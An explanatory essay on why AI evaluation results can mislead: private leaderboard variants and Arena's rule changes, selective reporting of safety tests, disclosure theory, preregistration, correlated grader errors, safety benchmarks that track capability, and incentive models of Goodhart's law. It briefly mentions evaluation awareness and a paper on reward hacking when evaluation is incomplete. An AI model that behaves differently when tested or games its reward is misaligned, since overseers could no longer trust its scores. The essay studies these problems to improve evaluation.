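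Arena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of the study. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit private variants, subject to capacity. In the study's simulation, private testing raised a rating by about 100 points, but Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the variants' scores themselves. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

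Arena is right about the simulation. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. If luck is independent across variants, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so neither figure measures what happens on the site.

Arena also correctly noted that the two identical entries had overlapping confidence intervals, so the 17-point gap was within ordinary noise. But a developer could exploit that noise by choosing which rating to keep. If it kept the 1069 and discarded the 1052, it would pass four competitors without improving its model. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would be rated about 22 points too high until new votes corrected it.

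When the variants differ in quality, some of the gain is legitimate. Part of the 38-point gap between the two larger Aya models may reflect quality, in which case a developer that releases the higher-scoring one has released a better model. Arena said in its first reply to the study that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases, which stops a developer from simply reporting its best test result. This answer disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, who argued that the hidden scores would help people judge how well a company is doing at building useful models.

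The safeguard had already failed once, with Llama 4. Meta had entered an experimental version on the leaderboard that it had customised to please human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena would add the publicly available version.

Testing private variants also gives the developer more data, because it sees what users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their models' training data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by an AI model, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

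The site has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several variants anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. But the score of any model with a private test history is now labelled preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after release. In its original reply, Arena planned this label only for developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before its model's public release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) did not include this rule.

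New votes should remove nearly all the luck from a published score, because the developer can no longer choose among them. But they don't reveal the results that stayed private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time, but its policy does neither.

### Three passes out of how many?

Selection does more damage when the published result is a pass or a fail, because no later votes will correct it. Suppose a safe model passes any given safety test with probability 0.8 and an unsafe model with probability 0.5, and the tests' errors are independent. A system card lists three passes. If the developer ran exactly three tests, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is

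$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^3 \approx 4.1$$

If the developer ran ten tests and printed any three that the model passed, a reader learns only that there were at least three passes to choose from. A safe model manages that 99.99% of the time and an unsafe one 94.5% of the time, so the ratio is

$$\frac{0.9999}{0.945} \approx 1.06$$

| Tests run | Passes printed | Likelihood ratio | A reader who began at 50% moves to |
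|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.10 | 80% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.62 | 72% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.88 | 65% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.06 | 51% |

The published results are true in every row, but even one unreported test makes the passes noticeably less informative, and with ten tests they are almost uninformative.

The developer's publishing habits matter as much as the number of tests. If a reader knows that the developer ran ten tests and always prints every pass, then three passes imply seven failures. The ratio becomes

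$$1.6^3 \times 0.4^7 \approx 0.0067$$

or about 149 to 1 in favour of the model being unsafe. The same three lines in a system card can therefore be fairly good evidence of safety, no evidence, or strong evidence of danger.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which sellers know more about a product than buyers do. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions a seller will reveal even mediocre quality, because buyers would assume something worse if the seller stayed silent.

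Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A developer can publish its true score at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer above 50 does better by publishing. Those still silent are below 50, so readers should expect them to average 25. Every developer above 25 then has a reason to publish, and readers lower their estimate again. This process, known as unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing, so readers should assume that a silent developer scored zero.

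The argument breaks down if readers don't know whether the developer has a result at all. Ronald Dye analysed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose each developer has a score with probability $p$ and otherwise never ran the test, and it has no way to prove that it didn't. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, developers publish everything above the cut-off

$$t = 100 \times \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

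and hide everything below it. If three quarters of developers have run the test, the cut-off is 33. Half of the silent developers then have no result and would score 50 on average, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Readers who can't tell them apart should expect 33, so a developer with a score of 10 is better off saying nothing. If 99% have run the test, the cut-off drops to 9.

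The meaning of silence depends largely on what readers know about the testing. When Meta released Llama 4, it disclosed that it had tested the model for biological and hacking risks but didn't publish the results. Readers knew that results existed and could reasonably suspect that they were unwelcome. Security can justify withholding the details of a weapons test, but it's a weaker reason for withholding the overall result. Silence can also mean that no test was run. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies, records that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biological risks and didn't cover chemical ones. Anthropic therefore had no chemical result to hide, though a reader might still ask why it hadn't tested for chemical risks.

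Environmental impact is harder to fit into the theory. A developer that trains a large model can at least estimate its electricity use, so readers should assume the information exists and count silence against the developer. Yet more than half of the release reports contain nothing on the subject. Perhaps customers don't care enough to draw that inference. Most competitors are also silent, which may keep any one company from standing out. Some outside graders try to pressure developers to disclose by scoring silence as zero.

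Private testing makes silence harder to interpret than in the case Dye studied. There, readers know how likely it is that a result exists, and there is only one result to hide. People who read a system card usually don't know how many tests the developer ran, or on how many versions of the model. Even an honest developer can't easily reassure them, because it can show that it ran the tests in its card but can't prove that it ran no others. A developer can also skip a test if it fears the result, and then it truthfully has nothing to report.

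### Fixing the list of tests in advance

A developer can make its published results more informative by committing to a list of tests before it runs them, and then publishing every result. Researchers call this preregistration. The list has to specify the settings, the model version, the grader and the result that would count as dangerous, because a developer that can change any of these afterwards can still choose the outcome it prefers.

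A developer with a safe model has something to gain from this. In the example with ten tests, a safe model passes eight on average. If the developer publishes eight passes and two failures from a list fixed in advance, the likelihood ratio is

$$1.6^8 \times 0.4^2 \approx 6.9$$

An unsafe model would pass five on average, for a ratio of about 0.11. That is stronger evidence than three passes out of three, and far stronger than three passes picked from ten. The two failures look bad in a launch announcement, but the record is complete.

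*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations, and the STREAM criteria include whether the developer preregistered the results that would disprove its conclusion. According to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a request for funding to build a preregistration tool, the *Evaluation Cards* audit found its preregistration field filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. The applicants have a reason to quote that number, and an empty field doesn't prove that nobody preregistered, but the figure still suggests that preregistration is rare.

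The most obvious way to cheat is to run the tests privately first and then list the ones the model passed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoided this by committing to test models that did not yet exist. On March 25, 2026, the researchers registered their data, 11 test configurations, rules for excluding answers and criteria for choosing future models from four companies. They later ran the plan on the six models that qualified. Outside researchers can copy this method fairly easily. It works less well for a developer, which tests many unfinished versions during training and may know roughly how the final model will score long before anyone else can see the model. A developer would have to register its list before training begins, but it could then train the model to do well on those tests.

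A list fixed that early will also miss things, such as an unexpected ability that testers discover halfway through. They should be free to add a test for it, as long as they label it as an addition and publish the result whether or not it is favourable. A commitment to publish does not make a test more informative.

Some tests are too sensitive to describe in public. A developer can instead publish a hash of its list of tests, a short code calculated from the text, so that anyone who later sees the list can check that nobody has altered it. But the developer could also publish hashes of ten different lists and reveal only the one that turned out well. To prevent this, someone, possibly a regulator, would have to count the hashes and insist on seeing every list. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California already requires large developers to send a state office regular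 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It also proposes that redactions in published versions should protect sensitive information but not hide findings merely because they are unfavourable to the developer.

Private variants are easiest to count when someone other than the developer runs the test. Arena knows how many each developer has entered, and it could publish that number beside the score without identifying the variants. As long as the number stays secret, readers can use a method from Yang and Chen to calculate how many private variants a developer could have tried before a published lead lost its statistical support. On the older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, they found that as few as three would be enough to undermine the third-ranked model's lead, though the method can't show whether its developer tried that many.

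## How many separate things a scorecard measures

Even a complete list of results can provide less evidence than its length suggests. Ten good safety scores may reflect ten separate strengths, one strength measured ten times, or one mistake repeated in all ten tests.

Correlation between indicators can help answer two different questions. One is whether the indicators measure different properties, such as honesty and resistance to jailbreaks. If models that do well on one indicator nearly always do well on another, adding the second indicator tells us little. The other question is whether the indicators are separate evidence about the same property. In that case correlated scores are not a problem, since two thermometers in one room should also give similar readings. The indicators are less independent as evidence if their errors, meaning the gaps between their scores and the true values,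 are correlated.

### Ten indicators that are worth fewer than two

Suppose $n$ indicators measure the same property, and each equals the true value plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$. If any two errors have correlation $r$, the error of the average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

With independent errors, an average of $m$ indicators would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of indicators:

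$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten indicators at $r = 0.6$ have an effective number of $10/6.4$, or about 1.6. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$ but never exceeds it, so at $r = 0.6$ it stays below 1.7 however many indicators are added.

| Error correlation | 3 indicators | 10 indicators | 100 indicators | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
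| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The ceiling exists because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between indicators. An error common to all of them stays at full size.

Correlation between the errors in safety scores can greatly reduce how much the scores should change a reader's beliefs. Suppose each of ten scores has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the model being safe, and the errors are normally distributed. If the errors are independent, the combined ratio is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and a reader who began 50% confident that the model is safe should become 99.9% confident. If each pair of errors has a correlation of $r = 0.6$, the combined ratio is $2^{1.56}$, about 3, and the same reader should become only 75% confident.

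All of this applies outside AI too. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

Researchers have measured $r$ for AI judges, whose verdicts they can compare with trusted answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. Five were worth 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine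 were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

The effective number doesn't measure quality, though, and one excellent test can be more useful than ten poor ones with unrelated faults. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.8 on the same questions. But the three leading models were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the small ones.

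### What developer control adds to shared errors

If each error has a part common to all the indicators and an unrelated part of its own, $r$ is the common part's share of the variance:

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}+\sigma^2_{\text{own}}}$$

The shares of error variance that come from separate common causes add up. Suppose a shared grader accounts for 20% of the error variance in each of ten safety tests, shared training data for 10%, and the choice of model version for another 10%. Then $r$, the correlation between any two tests' errors, is 0.4, and the ten tests are equivalent to 2.2 independent tests. If the developer gave each test its own grader, with unrelated faults, $r$ would fall to 0.2 and the ten tests would be equivalent to 3.6 independent tests.

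Using a grader model from another company may not make its errors independent of those of the model it grades. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, close to the 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used much larger sets of models, however, found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same developer, and also if they are more accurate. A developer that grades its new model with one of its earlier ones therefore risks having both miss the same faults.

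Training data can affect the tested model as well as the grader. If questions from several benchmarks leak into a model's training data, the leak can inflate its scores on all of them. Shared training data may also give different companies' models the same mistaken beliefs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It offers overlapping training data as one explanation. Those correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistaken beliefs, because an event that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster a similar error.

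Most figures in a system card describe the same version of a model. If customers get a different version, as with the experimental Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, every score may be off in the same direction. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, would be another source of error shared across scores.

Nobody can calculate $r$ for the safety section of a system card, because nobody has the true values to compare the scores with. Readers can still look for its causes, such as a shared AI judge, harness or team of test writers. Ten tests that share all three deserve much less weight than ten tests that share none of them.

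### Safety scores that follow capability

Studying whether indicators measure different properties is easier, because it requires only scores. In the best-known attempt, *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked how far safety benchmarks merely rank models by general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They worked in three steps.

1. They built a matrix of scores, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counted for more merely because its scores were more spread out.
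2. They found the first principal component of the matrix. This is the set of weights $w_j$ (with squares summing to 1) for which the weighted totals vary most from model to model. With $B_{ij}$ as model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, its general capability score is $\sum_j w_j B_{ij}$. This one component captured about 71% of the variance in the matrix.
3. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. Spearman's measure compares rankings: it is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

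The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The researchers called correlations below 0.4 low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
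| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.88 |

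About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

WMDP is a knowledge test that counts wrong answers as safe, so its scores will almost always correlate negatively with capability. Ren and colleagues reasonably conclude that a developer can't pass off greater capability as progress on WMDP. But a reader who knows a model's capability score can predict its WMDP rank about as well as its QuALITY rank, because the correlations are about equally strong (−0.88 and 0.89). WMDP is therefore as redundant as QuALITY when counting the separate properties a scorecard measures. A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random numbers would also produce one.

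The choice of formula can determine whether a score tracks capability. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways on the same questions. The root-mean-square calibration error correlated with accuracy at 0.20, and the Brier score at 0.96. For a yes-or-no prediction, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence averages 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% averages 0.24, even though both are perfectly calibrated. A developer could therefore truthfully report a better Brier score as a calibration result when only accuracy had improved.

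### Objections to the capability test

A safety property may really improve with capability. A model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, which makes its users safer even if safety scores correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties improve as models grow. But they argue that developers should claim safety progress only for improvements beyond those that come with capability, and that safety researchers should work on the problems that larger models won't solve.

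Models rank in much the same order on TruthfulQA as on general capability, so a company's high TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that its safety work made the difference. The score still measures how often a model repeats misconceptions, but a buyer who already has the capability score learns little more from it about how the model ranks.

Correlations also depend on which models the researchers choose. The 2024 sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of the time. Across such a range, differences in capability can hide all other differences. If a few leading models are similarly capable, their scores on the same benchmark might differ for other reasons, such as how their developers trained them to refuse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, calls correlations "a good first step" and repeats the paper's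 advice to measure them again as training methods change.

A principal component does not explain why scores rise together. Psychologists have the same difficulty with human mental abilities, which also tend to be correlated. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that the standard theory of human abilities describes this pattern without explaining it.

The broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), partly confirms the 2024 result. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in their main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with other tests of the same safety property, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held when the researchers separately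 analysed models from before and after October 2024.

Desai and colleagues also found that test labels are a poor guide to how many separate things a scorecard measures. Reasoning tests and knowledge tests ranked models very similarly, so a launch table with a column for each may mostly measure one property. In contrast, two tests of "bias" or two tests of "refusal" often had a correlation near or below zero, so two bias scores side by side may measure different properties. They don't take these weak correlations as proof that the safety tests are bad, because a word like "bias" can cover several real and distinct problems.

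### Holding capability fixed

Two safety indicators can be correlated merely because both follow capability. Partial correlation measures what they have in common apart from that. For safety indicators $A$ and $B$ and capability $C$, it is

$$r_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB}-r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

Suppose the two indicators correlate at 0.64 with each other and at 0.8 with capability. The numerator of the partial correlation is $0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0$, so among models of equal capability, a good score on one indicator would not help predict the score on the other, even though 0.64 looks like decent agreement about safety. If the indicators had correlated at 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.44, and they would share something besides capability. If they had correlated at 0.5, it would be −0.39. The scores would still rise together across all models, but among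 equally capable models, a better score on one would tend to go with a worse score on the other.

Indicators with a partial correlation of zero may still measure something besides capability. In the example, capability explains 64% of the variance in each indicator ($0.8^2$). The remaining 36% could reflect a different safety property in each indicator or just noise, and we can't tell which from the partial correlation.

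Adjusting for capability can also remove too little or too much. If the capability score is a rough measure, some of capability's effect remains in both indicators, and they still seem related. If greater capability makes models more truthful, holding it fixed removes a real gain in safety from the comparison. The adjustment is useful for estimating what a developer added through safety work, but not for a customer who wants to know which model is more truthful.

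Scores on real safety tests don't always just reflect capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited agent-safety benchmarks with a median correlation of only 0.22. One benchmark still correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test after the paper adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests.

### The grid of traits and methods

When two indicators still agree among equally capable models, the agreement may come from a shared safety property or a shared grader. Psychological tests have the same problem. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait (the property it should measure) and a method (how it measures that property), either of which can affect the score.

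One example comes from a study of schoolchildren published in 1934. When classmates rated one another, their ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with the results of a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected how classmates judge each other in general more than they reflected courtesy.

To separate trait from method, Campbell and Fiske measure several traits by several methods each and arrange all the correlations in a grid. They look for four things:

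- Two methods of measuring the same trait should give clearly correlated results.
- That correlation should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
- It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

The children's ratings fail the third test badly, with 0.13 where the figure should exceed 0.74.

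The same tests could apply to a system card. Suppose a developer measures how honest a few dozen models are and how well they stay within set limits. It measures each trait twice, once with an automated audit scored by an AI grader and once with human testers who watch the model do realistic work. The invented correlations below show two ways the grid might turn out.

| Indicators compared | If the tests measure the properties | If the scores mostly reflect the method |
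|---|---|---|
| Honesty (audit) and honesty (human testers) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Honesty (audit) and obedience (audit) | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Honesty (audit) and obedience (human testers) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In the results on the right, the audit's scores alone would suggest that honest models are also obedient. The human testers' scores show that this pattern comes from the audit. If a card measures each property by only one method, readers see just the middle row and can't tell the two cases apart.

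The grid needs data from many models, but a single system card rarely covers enough of them. A correlation of 0.5 across seven models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. Developers could add the unfinished versions they save during training, though versions from one training run resemble each other and so add less information than the same number of separately trained models. The methods must also differ in substance. If the human testers saw the AI grader's verdicts first, an error shared by both would look like confirmation in the grid.

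Desai and colleagues adapted the grid to public benchmarks, which don't come in neat combinations of trait and method. Among bias benchmarks, they found that the gender and race versions of one benchmark resembled each other more than the gender versions of two different benchmarks did. They then used a regression on tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to predict how strongly pairs of benchmarks correlate. A shared answer-and-scoring format, such as multiple choice, had about twice the weight of a shared subject (0.275 against 0.138). When they divided formats only into tests with an AI judge and all others, a shared format had a weight of 0.526 and a shared subject no longer raised the correlation. The AI judge may not be the whole cause, because those tests also asked for free-form answers.

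BBQ is a test of social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "not answerable". A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. In their results, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This matters for system cards because BBQ is often the only bias indicator reported for recent commercial releases.

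Checking a new test this way need not be expensive, because Desai and colleagues published their models' answers and scores. Anyone designing a safety test can run it on some of the same models and see whether its ranking resembles those from other tests of the same property, from a reasoning test, or from other tests marked by the same kind of judge.

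## How developers respond when an indicator is rewarded

A test that measures something new can lose that advantage once a good score brings in customers or satisfies a regulator, because developers then have a reason to build their models around the test. Economists have studied the same problem in pay. An employer who pays for the easily measured part of a job gets more of that part and may get less of the rest.

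### One reward and two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them, and those imperfectly. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may work harder, but may also spend less time teaching creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't cover.

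The worker adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more would only just make up for the extra burden. The result depends on how the tasks affect each other. Two tasks are substitutes if doing more of one makes the other harder, for instance because both take up the same hours, and complements if it makes the other easier.

Suppose an AI developer can work on its model's coding ability ($e_1$) and on its honesty about its own mistakes ($e_2$), at a total cost of

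$$\tfrac12 e_1^2+\tfrac12 e_2^2+\tfrac12 e_1e_2$$

The last term makes the tasks substitutes, because they compete for the same staff and computing power. If the developer earns $p_1$ per unit of coding and $p_2$ per unit of honesty, it works until

$$e_1+\tfrac12 e_2=p_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12 e_1+e_2=p_2$$

Customers pay 1 for each unit of coding and 1 for each unit of honesty. Then a popular leaderboard starts to publish coding scores, and the publicity is worth another 1 per unit of coding. Later the leaderboard adds an honesty score, which is worth another 1 per unit of honesty.

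| Published scores | Reward for coding | Reward for honesty | Coding effort | Honesty effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Coding | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Coding and honesty | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

When only the coding score exists, the developer stops working on honesty, even though customers pay as much for it as before. At a coding effort of 2, even the first unit of honesty work costs the developer 1 (half of 2, from the interaction term), which is all that customers pay for it. The developer's total effort rises from 1.33 to 2 and the improvement in its coding score is real, so Goodhart's law can apply without any cheating.

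Whether the coding score does harm depends on what the two qualities are worth. Suppose each unit of either quality is worth an additional 1 to people who don't pay the developer, such as those who rely on software its customers write. The total value minus the developer's cost is then 2 with no scores or with the coding score alone, and 2.67 with both scores. Making the coding score worth ½ per unit instead of 1 would raise the net value from 2 to 2.17.

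Holmstrom and Milgrom give a general formula for the best reward on a measured task when nobody can measure the other one:

$$b_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\,\bigl(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\bigr)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of the two qualities to people who don't pay for them, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the score, and $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how fast the cost of each task rises (1 in the example), and $C_{12}$ is the interaction (½). Without noise, the best reward is 1 − ½ = ½. If honesty is worth more than twice as much as coding to those who don't pay, the formula gives a negative number, and no reward for coding would be better than a positive one. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that a homeowner hiring a builder should pay a fixed price, with no bonus for finishing on time, if careful work is essential but impossible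 to measure.

The conclusion reverses if the tasks are complements. With an interaction term of −½ instead of ½, both efforts start at 2, and rewarding the coding score raises effort on coding to 3.33 and on honesty to 2.67. This could happen in AI development, since a model that reasons better may write better code and also detect more of its own mistakes. Holmstrom and Milgrom support their model with evidence from ordinary firms, such as electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This evidence doesn't show whether safety work and capability work are substitutes for an AI developer.

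### Inflation that readers can't subtract

In the example, the coding score rises only if the model gets better at coding, but a real developer may also be able to inflate the score directly, perhaps by training on questions in the benchmark's format. Suppose one model would score 70 without inflation and a rival would score 72. If both developers inflate by 6, readers see 76 and 78, which is still the right order, and anyone who knows the size of the inflation can subtract it. The developers have wasted money, but readers have lost no information. If the weaker model's developer inflates by 6 and the other by only 2, readers see 76 and 74 and choose the wrong model. They can't correct the scores without knowing how much each developer inflated.

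In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) studied people who differ in their natural behaviour (what they would do if nobody were watching) and their gaming ability (how easily they can improve what others see). They found that as the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about the natural behaviour they care about.

A simplified version shows why. Let a developer with gaming ability $\gamma$ inflate its score by $g$ points at a cost of $g^2/2\gamma$. If each point is worth $b$, it chooses $g=b\gamma$, and its published score is its true quality $q$ plus $b\gamma$. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality is

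$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+b^2\sigma_\gamma^2}$$

With normal distributions, a standard deviation of 5 for quality and one of 2 for gaming ability, the scores get worse as the reward grows:

| Reward per point | Share of variation due to quality | Chance that the higher-scoring of two models is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 88% |
| 2 | 61% | 79% |
| 3 | 41% | 72% |

Frankel and Kartik also show that a new audience can make an indicator less informative for its existing audience. Suppose investors start to follow a benchmark that only engineers followed before, which doubles the reward per point. The engineers' chance of picking the better model then falls from 88% to 79%.

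These figures probably overstate the damage somewhat, because careful readers would give a heavily gamed score less weight, which would reduce the reward for gaming it. The damage also depends on which developers are good at gaming. If those with the best models are also the best at inflating scores, the ranking stays correct and gaming only exaggerates the gaps between scores.

### When another indicator helps

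Adding an indicator improves developers' behaviour most when it measures a neglected quality that competes for effort with a well-rewarded one. In the example, adding the honesty score raises effort on honesty from 0 to 1.33 and lowers effort on coding from 2 to 1.33. A reader who follows only the coding score would therefore think that developers' behaviour had got worse. A second coding test would not have raised effort on honesty and could have increased the reward for coding.

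The reward also has to be large enough. With the costs in the example, the developer does no honesty work unless the reward for honesty is more than half the reward for coding. Suppose customers pay 1 for coding but only 0.2 for honesty, because they rarely notice dishonesty. The developer then does no honesty work even before any scores exist. Adding a coding score can't reduce honesty work any further, but it does raise the reward that an honesty score would need. The honesty score would have to be worth more than 0.3 without the coding score, and more than 0.8 with it.

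A new indicator is useful to readers if differences in quality affect it more than differences in developers' ability to game it do. It may also change what developers disclose elsewhere. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, a theoretical paper on several informed parties reporting to one reader, finds that if hiding or falsifying information is costly, each party reveals more when the others do. One plausible reason is that another source is likely to expose whatever a party hides. If publishing verified information is costly instead, each party can leave the work to the others, and the reader may be worse off with more sources. A legal penalty for concealing test results would therefore make outside testing more useful, while expensive reporting requirements could make it less useful.

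### Four papers on AI tests

Researchers applied models of this kind to AI tests in 2026. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) examines what an AI model neglects when its evaluation covers only some qualities. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies developers who compete for rank. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each test item should count, and *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) examines tests that developers can't predict.

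| Paper | What it proves | Simulation or extrapolation | Work with real AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Huang | An optimised model neglects unmeasured qualities | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues | When a leaderboard can settle | Curves extended beyond the training data | Five Qwen2.5 models, trained on nine benchmarks |
| Haupt and colleagues | The best weights for test items | None | Cost and noise of items, measured on small open models |
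| Truong and colleagues | Upper limits on the loss from narrow testing | A simulated developer facing 400 tasks | Real test results used to build the simulation |

None of them observed how a company responded to a change in the rules.

### Qualities the evaluation leaves out

In Wang and Huang's paper, the agent is the AI model itself and the evaluation is whatever rewards it, so their result applies to a company only by analogy. The model divides a fixed amount of effort among $N$ qualities, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. Quality $i$ has true importance $w_i$ and, if the evaluation covers it, weight $r_i$ in the evaluation. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how strongly the evaluation influences the model's behaviour. The model acts as if a covered quality had weight $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$ and an uncovered one had weight only $(1-\lambda)w_i$.

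Suppose two qualities are equally important ($w=1$ for both), the evaluation measures only one of them, with a weight of 1, and $\lambda$ is ½. In the model, the measured quality then has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of ½. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, 80% of the effort goes to the measured quality and 20% to the other. The combined quality is about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best.

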